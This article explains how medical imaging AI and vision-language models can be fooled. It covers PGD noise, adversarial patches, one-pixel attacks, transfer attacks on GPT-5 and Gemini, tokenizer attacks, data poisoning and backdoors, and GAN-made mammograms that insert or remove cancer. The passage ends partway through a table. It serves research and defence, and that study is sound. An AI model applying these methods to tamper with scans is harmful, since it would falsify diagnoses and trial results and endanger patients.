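# Corrupted medical images and the deep learning systems that read them in clinical trials

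## How diagnostic algorithms learn from images, and where the images can be corrupted

Deep learning systems for medical imaging are programs that take an X-ray, a scan or a digital picture of a tissue slide and return a diagnosis, a measurement or a score. Developers train them on images for which doctors have already supplied the answer, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the program until its answers agree with the doctors', rather than writing rules for recognising a tumour. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, announced its approval of the first such program that can make a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

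Diagnostic programs depend on images both during training and when they read a new patient's scan. Anyone who alters the images at either point can change the answers, and anyone who also controls the test images can make a poor program look good. This is a problem for medical research too, because drug companies use image readings to judge whether a treatment works. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, warned that altered images could let the people who run a drug study "put their thumb on the scale".

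### From picture to trained network

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. In the simplest greyscale format the numbers run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the 256 values that 8 bits can encode. Medical images often have finer gradations. *Image annotation and curation in radiology* (Galbusera and Cina, 2024) describes 12-bit and 16-bit images as common, which allows 4,096 or 65,536 shades. A CT scan, which is a stack of X-ray slices through the body, forms a three-dimensional grid. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) reports that a scan of the lungs has more than 157 million values. Changing every value by a shade or two would be hard for a doctor to notice, but it would alter millions of the numbers that a program works from.

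The convolutional neural network is a long-established design for such programs. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain it for radiologists in *Convolutional neural networks*. The network lays a small grid of numbers, typically 3 by 3, over each position in the image, multiplies each number by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. One such grid, or kernel, may respond to horizontal edges and another to outlines. The sums form new grids, which later layers process in the same way, and this lets those layers respond to more complex patterns. A final layer turns the result into a probability, say 0.9 for "cancer". Many newer systems use another design, the vision transformer, but training sets the adjustable numbers in both.

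Training starts from an image and its label, the answer that a doctor has given. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label. With one common choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. If the label is "cancer" and the output is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if the output is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The computer then works out how the loss *L* would change if each adjustable number *w* in the network rose slightly, and moves *w* a small step the other way:

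*w* ← *w* − α · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate α sets the size of each step. Repeating these steps over many images brings the outputs closer to the labels. Labelled medical images are scarce, so developers often start with a network already trained on everyday photographs and then adjust it on medical ones.

This procedure does not check whether the labels are true or whether the pattern that lowers the loss is related to disease. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) cites a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at one hospital, and the model used that difference instead of the relevant signs in the lungs.

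### How developers measure accuracy

A network can also do well on its training images by memorising their incidental noise, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore train on one part of their data, use a second part to choose between versions of the model, and keep a third, the test set, for a final measurement on images not used in training. Engineers call the second part the validation set, but in medicine, as Yamashita and colleagues point out, "validation" usually means the check on the finished model. A validation study, in this medical sense, measures how accurate a diagnostic algorithm is on images outside its training data.

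Kulkarni and colleagues give a small example of what such a measurement can hide. A classifier reads 100 images, of which 10 show disease.

| | Algorithm: healthy | Algorithm: diseased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually healthy | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Actually diseased | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the algorithm classifies correctly, (80 + 5) / 100, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels healthy, 80 / 90, or 0.89. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it detects, 5 / 10, or 0.50. The algorithm is 85% accurate even though it misses half the diseased cases, and a program that labeled every image healthy would be 90% accurate.

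Most classifiers produce a score, and sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off, which sets how high a score must be to count as disease. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The 10 diseased and 90 healthy cases above make 900 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.8 would mean that the diseased case scores higher in 720 of them. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A value near 0 means that the model ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, which random guessing on a reasonable number of cases would not produce. Kulkarni and colleagues caution that AUROC can give too favourable a picture when disease is rare.

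Testing an algorithm on images from the same hospital as its training images, called internal validation, can reveal overfitting but not peculiarities or tampering that affect both sets. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, only a fraction of published studies report external validation, which uses images from elsewhere.

### The path of one image

Take a chest CT scan. A technician runs the scanner from a workstation, typically a Windows PC, which sends the images to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the central store from which radiologists call up scans. They travel as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images, in which the pixel grid sits alongside the patient's details and the scanner settings. Mirsky and colleagues describe the hospital network, Galbusera and Cina the making of a dataset, and Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning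 Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, the staff whose ordinary jobs bring them into contact with training data. Put together, their accounts give roughly this route:

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and its workstation | Technicians, service engineers | The image as the scanner produces it, the patient's details |
| Network and archive | Radiologists, other departments, administrative and IT staff, software suppliers | The stored scan, or the scan in transit |
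| Research dataset | Data analysts, research coordinators, the people who label images | The copied images, the labels, the selection of cases |
| Model in training | Developers, suppliers of ready-trained networks | The training data, the network's internal numbers |
| Finished model in use | Whoever submits the image, operators of the software or cloud service | The copy that the model reads |
| Decision | Doctors, insurers, drug trial staff | The recorded result |

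Oncology, cardiology and surgery departments usually have access to the archive, and so does the assistant who books appointments, from a computer that also receives outside email. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) reports that until 2004 the DICOM standard gave a viewing workstation no way to pass on which user was requesting an image. It also cites surveys between 2015 and 2020 that each found hundreds of archives exposed to the internet. DICOM supports encryption but does not require it (*Web-Based DICOM Viewers*), and Mirsky and colleagues learned from their enquiries that hospitals do not commonly encrypt image traffic on their internal networks.

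To make a digital image of tissue, laboratory staff fix, slice and stain a sample, and a scanner then captures the glass slide. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* includes the slide holder and the coverslip among the places where tampering could occur, so an image could be corrupted before any digital file exists.

Altering a scan in the archive can mislead both the radiologist and the algorithm. After that, the algorithm's copy legitimately differs from the radiologist's because it is processed for the model. In *Pediatric radius torus fractures in x-rays*, researchers converted 12-bit and 16-bit X-rays of children's wrists from the Medical University of Graz to 8 bits, cut off the extreme grey values, sharpened local contrast and resized the images. Tampering with the algorithm's copy leaves the patient's record intact, and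 a simple comparison with the original would not expose it, since processing changes every file anyway.

Labels are at least as vulnerable to corruption as images, and a false label can be hard to recognise because honest experts disagree. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which agreement between readers ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 depending on the finding, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In another study, radiologists reached consensus on 41.8% of cases after independent readings and on 96.8% after a process for resolving disagreements. Many projects instead use software to extract labels from written reports, where radiologists often leave out minor or borderline findings.

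### Four kinds of corruption

A test-time attack, or evasion attack, alters an image that a trained model is about to read, without changing the model. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the change may be too faint for a person to see. Finlayson and colleagues single out this kind of attack because someone who can only submit images can influence the result without altering the model or accessing the computers that run it. Knowledge of the model still helps. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings and uses the same kind of calculation as training, but keeps the network fixed and finds changes to the pixels that would increase the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and often builds the adversarial example against a substitute model.

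Someone can also change what the image shows. An altered scan may show a tumour the patient does not have or omit one the patient does have, and a generated scan may depict no real patient. Such images can deceive a radiologist even when no algorithm is involved, so the natural place to introduce them is upstream, at the scanner, on the network or in the archive. The distinction between this and a test-time attack has become less clear. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses an image generator to make clinically plausible changes that cause a model to err, and warns that a system that resists faint pixel noise may still fail on these changes.

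Data poisoning happens earlier, in the training set. The attacker alters images, labels or both, and the network learns a false association. In a backdoor attack, the most studied form, the model behaves normally unless an image contains a mark the attacker chose, called the trigger. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so the measured accuracy can stay high. Abtahi and colleagues list staff who could add poisoned cases during their normal work, including radiology technicians and research coordinators. Their scenarios come from threat modelling, not from known incidents.

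In an enhancement attack, someone who holds a whole dataset, usually a researcher or company, alters both the training and test images to make a model look more accurate. For example, they might add to each image a faint pattern that corresponds to its label. The model learns the pattern and then finds it again in the test images, so its accuracy looks excellent although it may have learned little about the disease. Splitting the data into training and test sets does not protect against this, because the same person has altered both. Images from an outside hospital would not carry the pattern.

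### Accident and intent

Images can also be corrupted unintentionally. Scanners from different manufacturers produce different images. Conversion to JPEG, a format that saves space by discarding information, can remove detail and add artefacts. The FDA's *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards Guidance for Industry* (2018) describes how a software upgrade partway through a drug trial can change the way a scanner constructs its images, and doctors may then mistake the difference for a change in the patient.

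Accidents of this sort can do as much damage as an attack, but they are not aimed at a particular answer. Finlayson and colleagues note that adversarial examples are not random and occupy a comparatively small part of the space of possible images, so ordinary noise is unlikely to produce one. Attacks are harder to distinguish from accidents when the attacker wants the result to look accidental. Abtahi and colleagues argue that a poisoned model whose errors fall mainly on one group of patients could be mistaken for a model with a familiar bias, which might delay discovery for months or years.

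### Two settings for the word "trial"

The term "clinical trial" is used for two kinds of study involving algorithms and medical images. In a drug trial, researchers test a treatment in patients, and some of the results may come from images. In a validation study, researchers test the algorithm itself by comparing its answers with trusted diagnoses. Corrupted images can lead to a wrong conclusion about the drug in the first kind of study and about the algorithm in the second. Errors in a validation study can also affect drug trials, because drug researchers may choose an algorithm based on its validation results.

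A drug trial judges its treatment by an endpoint, a measurement that the researchers fix in advance. For a cancer drug, this might be the time until the tumours on a patient's CT scans have grown by a set amount. Readings vary between hospitals, and a doctor who knows that a patient received the new drug may be inclined to see improvement. Many trials therefore use central reading, in which the hospitals send their images to a few designated experts who do not treat the patients. They also use blinding, so the readers don't know who received the treatment. The FDA considers this blinding almost always critical, but it accepts readings at the individual hospitals where measurements are routine and the trial's design controls bias in other ways.

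Central reading adds steps to an image's route. The hospital removes the patient's name and sends a copy to the reading centre, whose staff log it, check its quality and may remove marks that could reveal the treatment. The results then go to the company paying for the trial. An algorithm can assist the expert readers at the centre or produce the measurement itself. Blinding limits how much a reader's expectations can affect the result, whether or not the reader uses software. It does not protect against someone who knows which patients received the drug and can alter their images before they are read.

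## Invisible changes to test images: the Harvard and MIT experiment on three diagnostic models

In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues, of Harvard Medical School and MIT, tested whether someone could control a model's diagnosis by altering the image. They trained three diagnostic models, then altered only the test images and left the models unchanged. They chose the models' three tasks because public images were available for each and because all three were well-known successes of deep learning in medicine.

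One model detected diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye from a competition on the data science site Kaggle. It separated eyes with moderate or worse damage (grade 2 and above) from the rest. A second detected pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, in X-rays from the public ChestX-Ray14 collection. A third, for melanoma, separated malignant from benign moles in dermoscopy images, magnified photographs of the skin, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. The team held back about 12% of the eye photographs and 15% of the other images for testing.

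Each model began as ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The team then trained it further on the medical images. On clean test images, the AUROC was 0.910 for retinopathy, 0.937 for pneumothorax and 0.858 for melanoma. The published systems that the team imitated had scored 0.936, 0.90 and 0.91 to 0.94 respectively on other data, so the team's models performed respectably, with melanoma the weakest.

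### Computing the noise

For the invisible attack, Finlayson and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), a method that Madry and colleagues had published in 2017. PGD keeps the network fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work out, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss. The calculation that drives training gives this for all the pixels at once.
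3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Bring back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the altered image.

As a formula, one round is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip( *x*ₜ + η · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*ₜ) )

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* rounds, *L* is the loss and η is the size of one move. The sign function keeps the direction, plus or minus, and discards how steeply the loss rises. The clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. With η = 0.005 and ε = 0.02, five upward moves would take a pixel from 0.500 to 0.525, and clipping returns it to 0.520. This return to the permitted range is the "projection" in the method's name.

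Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 rounds with ε set to 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 5 of the 255 steps between black and white in an 8-bit image. An older and cruder version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), makes a single move of size ε.

This is the white-box form of the attack. For the black-box version, the team trained a second model of the same design, computed the noise against it, and gave the altered images to the original model.

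### Why such small changes add up

A single-layer model is enough to show the effect. Suppose a program reads a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks such as ResNet-50. It multiplies each of the 50,176 pixel values by that pixel's weight and adds up the products to get a score *s*, which it converts into a probability of disease, 1 / (1 + e^−*s*). A healthy patient's image gets a score of −2.5, or a probability of 8%.

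The weights are 0.005 in size on average, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows them raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change now pushes the score upwards, and together they add

50,176 × 0.005 × 0.02 ≈ 5.0

The score becomes +2.5 and the probability of disease 92%, although no pixel has moved by more than 0.02.

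If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, the image receives just as much noise, but the pixels' contributions to the score, about 0.0001 each, mostly cancel. The sum of *n* random signs is typically about √*n* in size, and √50,176 is 224, so the score moves by roughly 224 × 0.0001, or 0.02, and the probability stays at 8%. The attacker's noise moves the score about 224 times as far as the random noise does, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

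Many components of deep networks are linear over short distances, though the networks as a whole are not. Finlayson and colleagues cite this local linearity as the usual explanation for adversarial examples. Because the linearity is only local, the best direction for altering an image changes as the image changes, so an attacker using PGD has to recalculate it in each round.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, ran a control that supports this in real networks. They computed PGD noise with a limit of 0.02, then shuffled its values at random among the pixels. The unshuffled noise cut the AUROC of their retinal models from 0.86 to 0.56, while the shuffled noise left it at 0.85. For models that detect cancer in lymph node slides, the AUROC was 0.87 without noise, 0.56 with the unshuffled noise and 0.87 with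 the shuffled noise.

### Patches, and a control for them

PGD noise fits only the image for which the attacker computed it, and the attacker needs access to the digital file. Finlayson and colleagues therefore also tested adversarial patches, a technique from Brown and colleagues (2017). A patch is a small, plainly visible picture that an attacker can paste onto any image. The attacker searches for the patch *p* that maximises

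the average of log P( *c* | A(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) )

A(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) is the image *x* after the attacker has pasted the patch *p* at position *l* with rotation and scaling *t*, and P is the probability the model gives to *c*, the answer the attacker wants. Because the average covers the whole training set and many positions and rotations, the finished patch works on new images and almost anywhere in the frame.

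Anything pasted onto a medical image might change a model's answer, if only by covering the lesion. To measure this effect, the team made "natural" patches from the real images that the model rated most likely to show the wanted answer. They pasted these in at the same scale and with random rotation. This was a strong control, roughly equivalent to a forger using photo-editing software to copy in the most convincing example of the disease.

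### Results

The first figure in each cell is accuracy and the second is AUROC.

| Test images | Diabetic retinopathy | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0%, 0.910 | 94.9%, 0.937 | 87.6%, 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00%, 0.000 | 0.00%, 0.000 | 0.00%, 0.000 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01%, 0.002 | 15.1%, 0.014 | 37.9%, 0.071 |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5%, 0.828 | 92.1%, 0.539 | 67.5%, 0.482 |
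| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3%, 0.000 | 0.00%, 0.000 | 0.00%, 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9%, 0.000 | 9.7%, 0.004 | 1.37%, 0.000 |

The three models got every test image wrong under white-box PGD. Their average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%, higher than the 90% to 96% on clean images, so referring only uncertain cases to a doctor would have caught none of them.

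The team pushed healthy images towards disease and diseased ones towards health, which requires knowing the right answer in advance. A person with something to gain would more likely push images in one direction. The AUROC of 0.000 therefore shows that an attacker could completely control the output of these models, but it can be misleading about how someone would use the attack.

The black-box noise was weaker, to a degree that varied by task. It cut the retinal model's accuracy to 0.01%, about one correct image in a test set of about 10,600, but the melanoma model still classified 37.9% of its images correctly. Patches transferred better than noise for pneumothorax and melanoma, perhaps because an attacker can change a patch's pixels as much as necessary.

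The natural patches, used as a control, also did some damage, especially to the melanoma model, whose accuracy fell by 20 points. For pneumothorax, they left accuracy at 92.1% but lowered AUROC almost to chance, as would be expected when healthy images far outnumber diseased ones and a model labels nearly everything healthy. The adversarial patches did far more damage than the natural ones in all three tasks, so covering part of the picture cannot alone explain their effect.

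In the 2018 version of their paper, Finlayson and colleagues describe the PGD noise as "minimally visible", and in the 2019 version they describe it as imperceptible to people. Both descriptions are the team's own impressions, and they report no test with doctors in either version.

They also explain why a cheat might prefer noise to the simpler method of submitting someone else's scan. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so a program could flag a substitute by comparing each submission with the patient's earlier images. Adversarial noise leaves those personal features in place. A cheat could also add it only to borderline cases, on which experts disagree anyway. The paper's scenarios include a dermatologist who uses noise to justify unnecessary surgery, an insurer that uses it to hide mild eye disease, and a company that shifts the tumour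 measurements in its own drug trial. An ophthalmologist could also fix a patch to the camera lens, and then a hash of the image file taken at the camera would not reveal the tampering.

### How much the attacker has to know

In the 2018 experiment, the black-box attacker's substitute model had the same ResNet-50 design and ImageNet pre-training as the target and, according to Bortsova and colleagues, the same training data. Finlayson and colleagues argued that this was realistic because most successful medical systems came from a few public designs. Bortsova and colleagues set out to measure how much each of these similarities contributes to transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another.

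The researchers used 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small image tiles from lymph node slides. On each dataset they trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 models, some pre-trained on ImageNet and some started from random weights. They split the training images into two halves with no patients in common, so that the attacker's substitute model could be trained on different patients from the target model. The attacker could not submit images to the target and see its outputs. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over both designs and over FGSM and PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.02.

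| Target, and the attacker's substitute | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-trained target, no attack** | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same design, pre-training and images | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different design, same pre-training and images | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Target with random start, no attack** | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design and images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
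| Different design, different patients, half as many images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The best-informed attacker reduced the retinal model's AUROC to 0.00, much as in the 2018 experiment. An attacker whose own model had a different design and was trained on half as many images, from different patients, barely lowered the performance of a retinal model whose training had started from random weights. Finlayson and colleagues' black-box retinal result is therefore near the worst end of the range.

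Pre-training raised the retinal models' AUROC on unaltered images by 0.08 but made them much easier to attack without access to the model itself. On lymph node tiles, it did not improve accuracy, and the pre-trained models were harder to fool. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models retain features from ImageNet, so two of them learn similar boundaries between sick and healthy, and noise that pushes an image across one model's boundary tends to push it across the other's.

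A small private training set did not reliably protect the target model. In this test, the target learned from a tenth of its half of the images, and the attacker's substitute model learned from the other half. The AUROC of retinal models trained from a random start fell only from 0.61 to 0.60 under attack, but a model with an AUROC of 0.61 is of little clinical use. The pre-trained version reached 0.88 on the same few images and fell to 0.13 when attacked using a substitute of the same design.

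Design can matter even within one family of networks. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) tested variants of ResNet on MRI scans. Models based on the ResNeXt variant better withstood noise made against other designs, and noise made against them worked less well on other models.

An outside attacker also has to keep the noise hard to see. Bortsova and colleagues set its strength at 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, about two and a half grey levels out of 255, because stronger noise began to show. They judged this by eye on a sample of images, and even at 0.02 the noise was faintly visible on chest X-rays. They thought a blinded test with medical experts would be the best way to check visibility but did not run one. Ma and colleagues, working with white-box attacks, had concluded that medical systems are easier to attack than systems for everyday photographs. Bortsova and colleagues doubted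 that this holds for outside attackers, because in their own trials the noise became visible before the attack was highly effective. However, those trials used models trained from random starting weights, and the pre-trained retinal models failed completely at the subtle setting.

### Changing a single pixel

An attacker can also change a single pixel by as much as necessary and leave the rest of the image alone. Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023) tried this, mainly on ResNet-50 models, in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels allows about 842 billion different one-pixel changes, too many to test, so they used a search method called differential evolution. It begins with 100 random candidates, each consisting of a position and a new colour or grey value. In each round it makes 100 new candidates by taking one old candidate and adding half the difference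 between two others. It then compares each new candidate with an old one and keeps the one that moves the model's answer more, for at most 100 rounds. The attacker needs the model's scores for the submitted images but no access to its internals.

The attacks were much better at making healthy images look diseased than the reverse. In a set of chest X-rays, changing one pixel made the model classify 64% of the healthy images as pneumonia, but changing one or even three pixels never made it classify a pneumonia image as healthy. On retinal cross-sections, changing one pixel made the model misclassify 62% of the healthy images, while attacks in the opposite direction succeeded 0% to 3% of the time. Without any attack, the X-ray model recognised every pneumonia case but only 65% of the healthy ones, so many healthy images were probably already close to the decision boundary.

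The study's highest success rates, 85% to 95%, come from X-rays that can have several diagnoses at once, where Tsai and colleagues counted any change to the list of diagnoses as a success. Changing one pixel made the model for these X-rays report 156 of 400 diseased images as "normal". But the researchers had trained the model without healthy images, and it reported "normal" whenever no disease scored above 50%, so a small drop in one score could be enough. A chest physician they interviewed thought the clinical danger was limited because doctors compare several images and read the patient's records, and considered only a false "normal" a serious concern.

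Tsai and colleagues suggest that faulty equipment could produce such images by chance. Their experiment gives little reason to worry about this, because the search could test thousands of candidate pixels on each image, while a stray pixel from a broken detector is equivalent to testing just one.

### From fixed diagnoses to written answers

Parts of this work are dated. The 2018 accuracies describe models that answer a single yes-or-no question, and the black-box figures overstate what an outsider could do to a system with private training data. The white-box finding has held up. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026), Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues found that PGD aimed directly at classifiers of chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images reduced the AUROC to 0.00 at every noise limit they tried.

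Newer vision-language models, which take an image with a written question and reply in words, are also vulnerable to these attacks. A single model of this type can handle many kinds of scan. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, fine-tuned openly available vision-language models on 71,333 pairs of images and questions from eight kinds of medical imaging, and tested them on another 17,662 pairs. The models answered 95% of the questions correctly on clean images and about 25% under PGD, the same method as in 2018 but with the loss computed over the words of the answer.

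*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on four open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose internal numbers are secret. The attack uses four substitutes, all public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. None of them was a copy of the attacked models or had been trained for the same diagnostic task. A language model first writes a wrong but plausible diagnosis, and the attack builds a target picture from that text. A segmentation program marks the diseased region, and the attack changes only the ten largest squares outside it, until the substitutes' internal description of the scan resembles that of the target picture. The calculation also includes a term that draws the model's attention away from the disease and towards the altered background.

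The main novelty is leaving the diseased region clean, which allowed noise of up to 16/255, several times stronger than that of Bortsova and colleagues. The attack scored 0.67 on the open model InternVL and about 0.41 on each of the commercial models. These scores combine another language model's grade for how misleading the answer was with a measure of how closely the altered image resembles the original, so they do not give the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis. The improvement over older attacks is uncertain, because the text gives 0.225 as the best earlier score on GPT-5 but the results table includes an earlier attack that scored 0.300. Both commercial models have since had successors, which the study did not test. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports a smaller demonstration in which noise made on substitute models led a vision-language model to confidently diagnose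 a patch of lung opacity as COVID-19.

Pathology has its own shared components, called foundation models, large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) presents a single faint noise pattern that can be added to any slide image. The pattern disrupts several of these networks, including some that were not used to compute it. It combines the advantages of the two 2018 attacks, because it is as faint as PGD noise and, like a patch, doesn't have to be recalculated for each image.

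Other researchers have dropped the pixel limit. The attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* adjusts an image generator's text input, without changing the generator or the diagnostic model, until the generated X-ray causes an error.

### Attacks on image tokenizers

Loughzali and colleagues targeted the image tokenizer, a component that many newer systems share. It converts a picture into a short sequence of codes, much as text software breaks a sentence into pieces. An encoder turns each part of the image into a list of numbers, and a quantizer replaces that list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Other software may then classify the codes directly, classify a picture rebuilt from them, or pass them to a model that answers questions. The weights of many tokenizers are public, so an attacker can study the tokenizer without access to the system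 built on it.

The team tested four tokenizers on three kinds of image, with a noise limit of about one grey level in 255. Two attacks did nearly opposite damage. The first used the correct diagnosis and the classifier's internal numbers, and cut the AUROC for rebuilt pictures to 0.013 or less with all four tokenizers, while the AUROC for classification straight from the codes stayed at 0.74 to 0.78. The second used no diagnoses, only the public weights, and pushed each list of numbers across the boundary to a different code and as far beyond it as the limit allowed. With the medical tokenizer MedITok, it cut the AUROC for classification from the codes from 0.919 to 0.239 but left the AUROC for rebuilt pictures at 0.923. A developer who tested only the rebuilt pictures or only the codes could wrongly conclude that the tokenizer was safe.

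MedITok was the most accurate of the four on clean images and the most fragile under the label-free attack. UniTok, which has the same design but was trained on general images, fell only from 0.907 to 0.721.

The label-free attack also worked on LLaVA-Med, a medical question-answering model that reads images through MedITok. With noise of up to about four grey levels, the model reported advanced diabetic retinopathy in a healthy retina and described a malignant skin lesion as benign. Only 1% of its answers remained correct. The attacker used neither the question nor the language model's internal numbers. Unlike the white-box and black-box attacks of 2018, this attack requires full knowledge of one public part of the system and no knowledge of the rest.

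In a control version, the attack stopped pushing once a code had changed. This version also altered practically all of the codes, yet 98% of the answers survived. The harm came from how far the attack moved the encoder's numbers, and counting changed codes would not have revealed it. Random noise of the same size changed 75% of the codes and was also harmless, which is hard to reconcile with the team's suggestion that ordinary compression or transmission faults might cause the same failures. The LLaVA-Med test covered one model and 20 images from each dataset, and Loughzali and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the large effects are more trustworthy than the small differences between tokenizers.

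## Added, removed and invented disease: altered scans that fool both algorithm and radiologist

The noise in the Harvard and MIT experiment did not remove the signs of disease, so a radiologist looking at the altered X-ray could still have seen the trapped air and overruled the program. That check is much weaker when the attacker changes what the image shows, for example by adding a tumour to a healthy lung. The program and the radiologist then work from the same false image, and the program may read it correctly but still give the wrong diagnosis for the patient.

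### Training a network to insert or remove cancer

Most of the early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart more reliably and the generator to make that harder. After training, the attacker needs only the generator.

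In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) trained a network on mammograms, X-rays of the breast, to make healthy breasts look cancerous and cancerous ones look healthy. It changed overall contrast first, then breast density and skin thickness, and only later added or removed lumps. In images of 256 by 256 pixels, the changes clearly misled only one of three radiologists. At 512 by 408 pixels they misled all three, whose AUROC for cancer fell from between 0.77 and 0.84 to between 0.59 and 0.69. But the altered images at this size had a grid-like pattern that let the radiologists identify them with an AUROC of at least 0.92. Clinical mammograms have roughly a hundred times as many pixels, and Becker and colleagues did not think the threat was imminent.

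Three years later, in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh (2021) worked at resolutions of up to 1,728 by 1,408 pixels. They had 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-proven cancer. They trained a diagnostic convolutional network on images from 80% of the women to separate cancer from healthy or benign findings, and kept images from another 10% for testing.

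They then trained two generators, one to make cancerous mammograms look healthy and the other to do the reverse. Training the removal generator means lowering this quantity:

loss = −D(G(*y*)) + ‖G(*y*) − *y*‖² / ‖*y*‖²

Here *y* is a real mammogram with cancer and G(*y*) is the generator's version of it. D is the discriminator's score, which rises as an image looks more like a real healthy mammogram, so −D falls as the signs of cancer disappear. The fraction measures how far the new image differs from the original. In an evenly bright image, darkening everything by 5% would add 0.0025 to the loss, while changing a patch that covers 1% of the image by 30% would add only 0.0009. A generator can therefore remove a small tumour with little added loss, but changing the rest of the breast as well would add more.

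The team first trained the generator to copy its input until the fraction fell below 0.002. They then trained the discriminator's last layer, and finally trained both networks together until the discriminator gave real and generated images almost the same score.

The discriminator started as a copy of the diagnostic model with a new last layer. The generators therefore trained against a network derived from the model they would later attack, an advantage an outsider would not have. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train generators on mammograms from elsewhere, but they did not test this.

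### How often the diagnostic model changed its answer

On real test images, the model had an AUROC of 0.82. It correctly classified 44 of 74 images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. The researchers then altered the test images and counted how many of these correct classifications became wrong.

| Alteration | Correct before | Wrong after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 | 42 | 95.5% |
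| Cancer inserted | 319 | 209 | 65.5% |
| Both | 363 | 251 | 69.1% |

The overall figure of 69.1% mostly reflects insertions, because the test set contained far more images without cancer. Removal worked more often, but the model already tended to miss cancer and had missed 30 of the 74 real cases. The rates were similar for smaller versions of the images (1,024 by 832 pixels), at 88.4% for removal and 66.7% for insertion.

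Zhou and colleagues also scored the model's answers against the diagnoses that the altered images were meant to show. Its AUROC was then 0.94, higher than on real mammograms. The generators had apparently produced clearer examples of what the model treats as cancer, or as its absence, than real mammograms provide. The radiologists in the study did not make diagnoses, so it is unknown whether a doctor would also have seen cancer in the altered images.

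### Five radiologists, before and after training

The five radiologists, all working in breast imaging, judged only whether each mammogram was real. They first looked at 100 real images to get used to the reduced resolution. They then judged another 100 real images without being told whether these were genuine. Three of the five accepted only 53% to 60% of the second set, so suspicion alone led them to reject many real images.

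The radiologists then judged 436 images, half of them altered. For training, each radiologist studied 100 examples that showed an original, its altered version and the difference between the two side by side, with no further explanation. They then judged 440 new images, again half of them altered.

| Radiologist (years in breast imaging) | Altered images recognised, before → after | Real images accepted, before → after |
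|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
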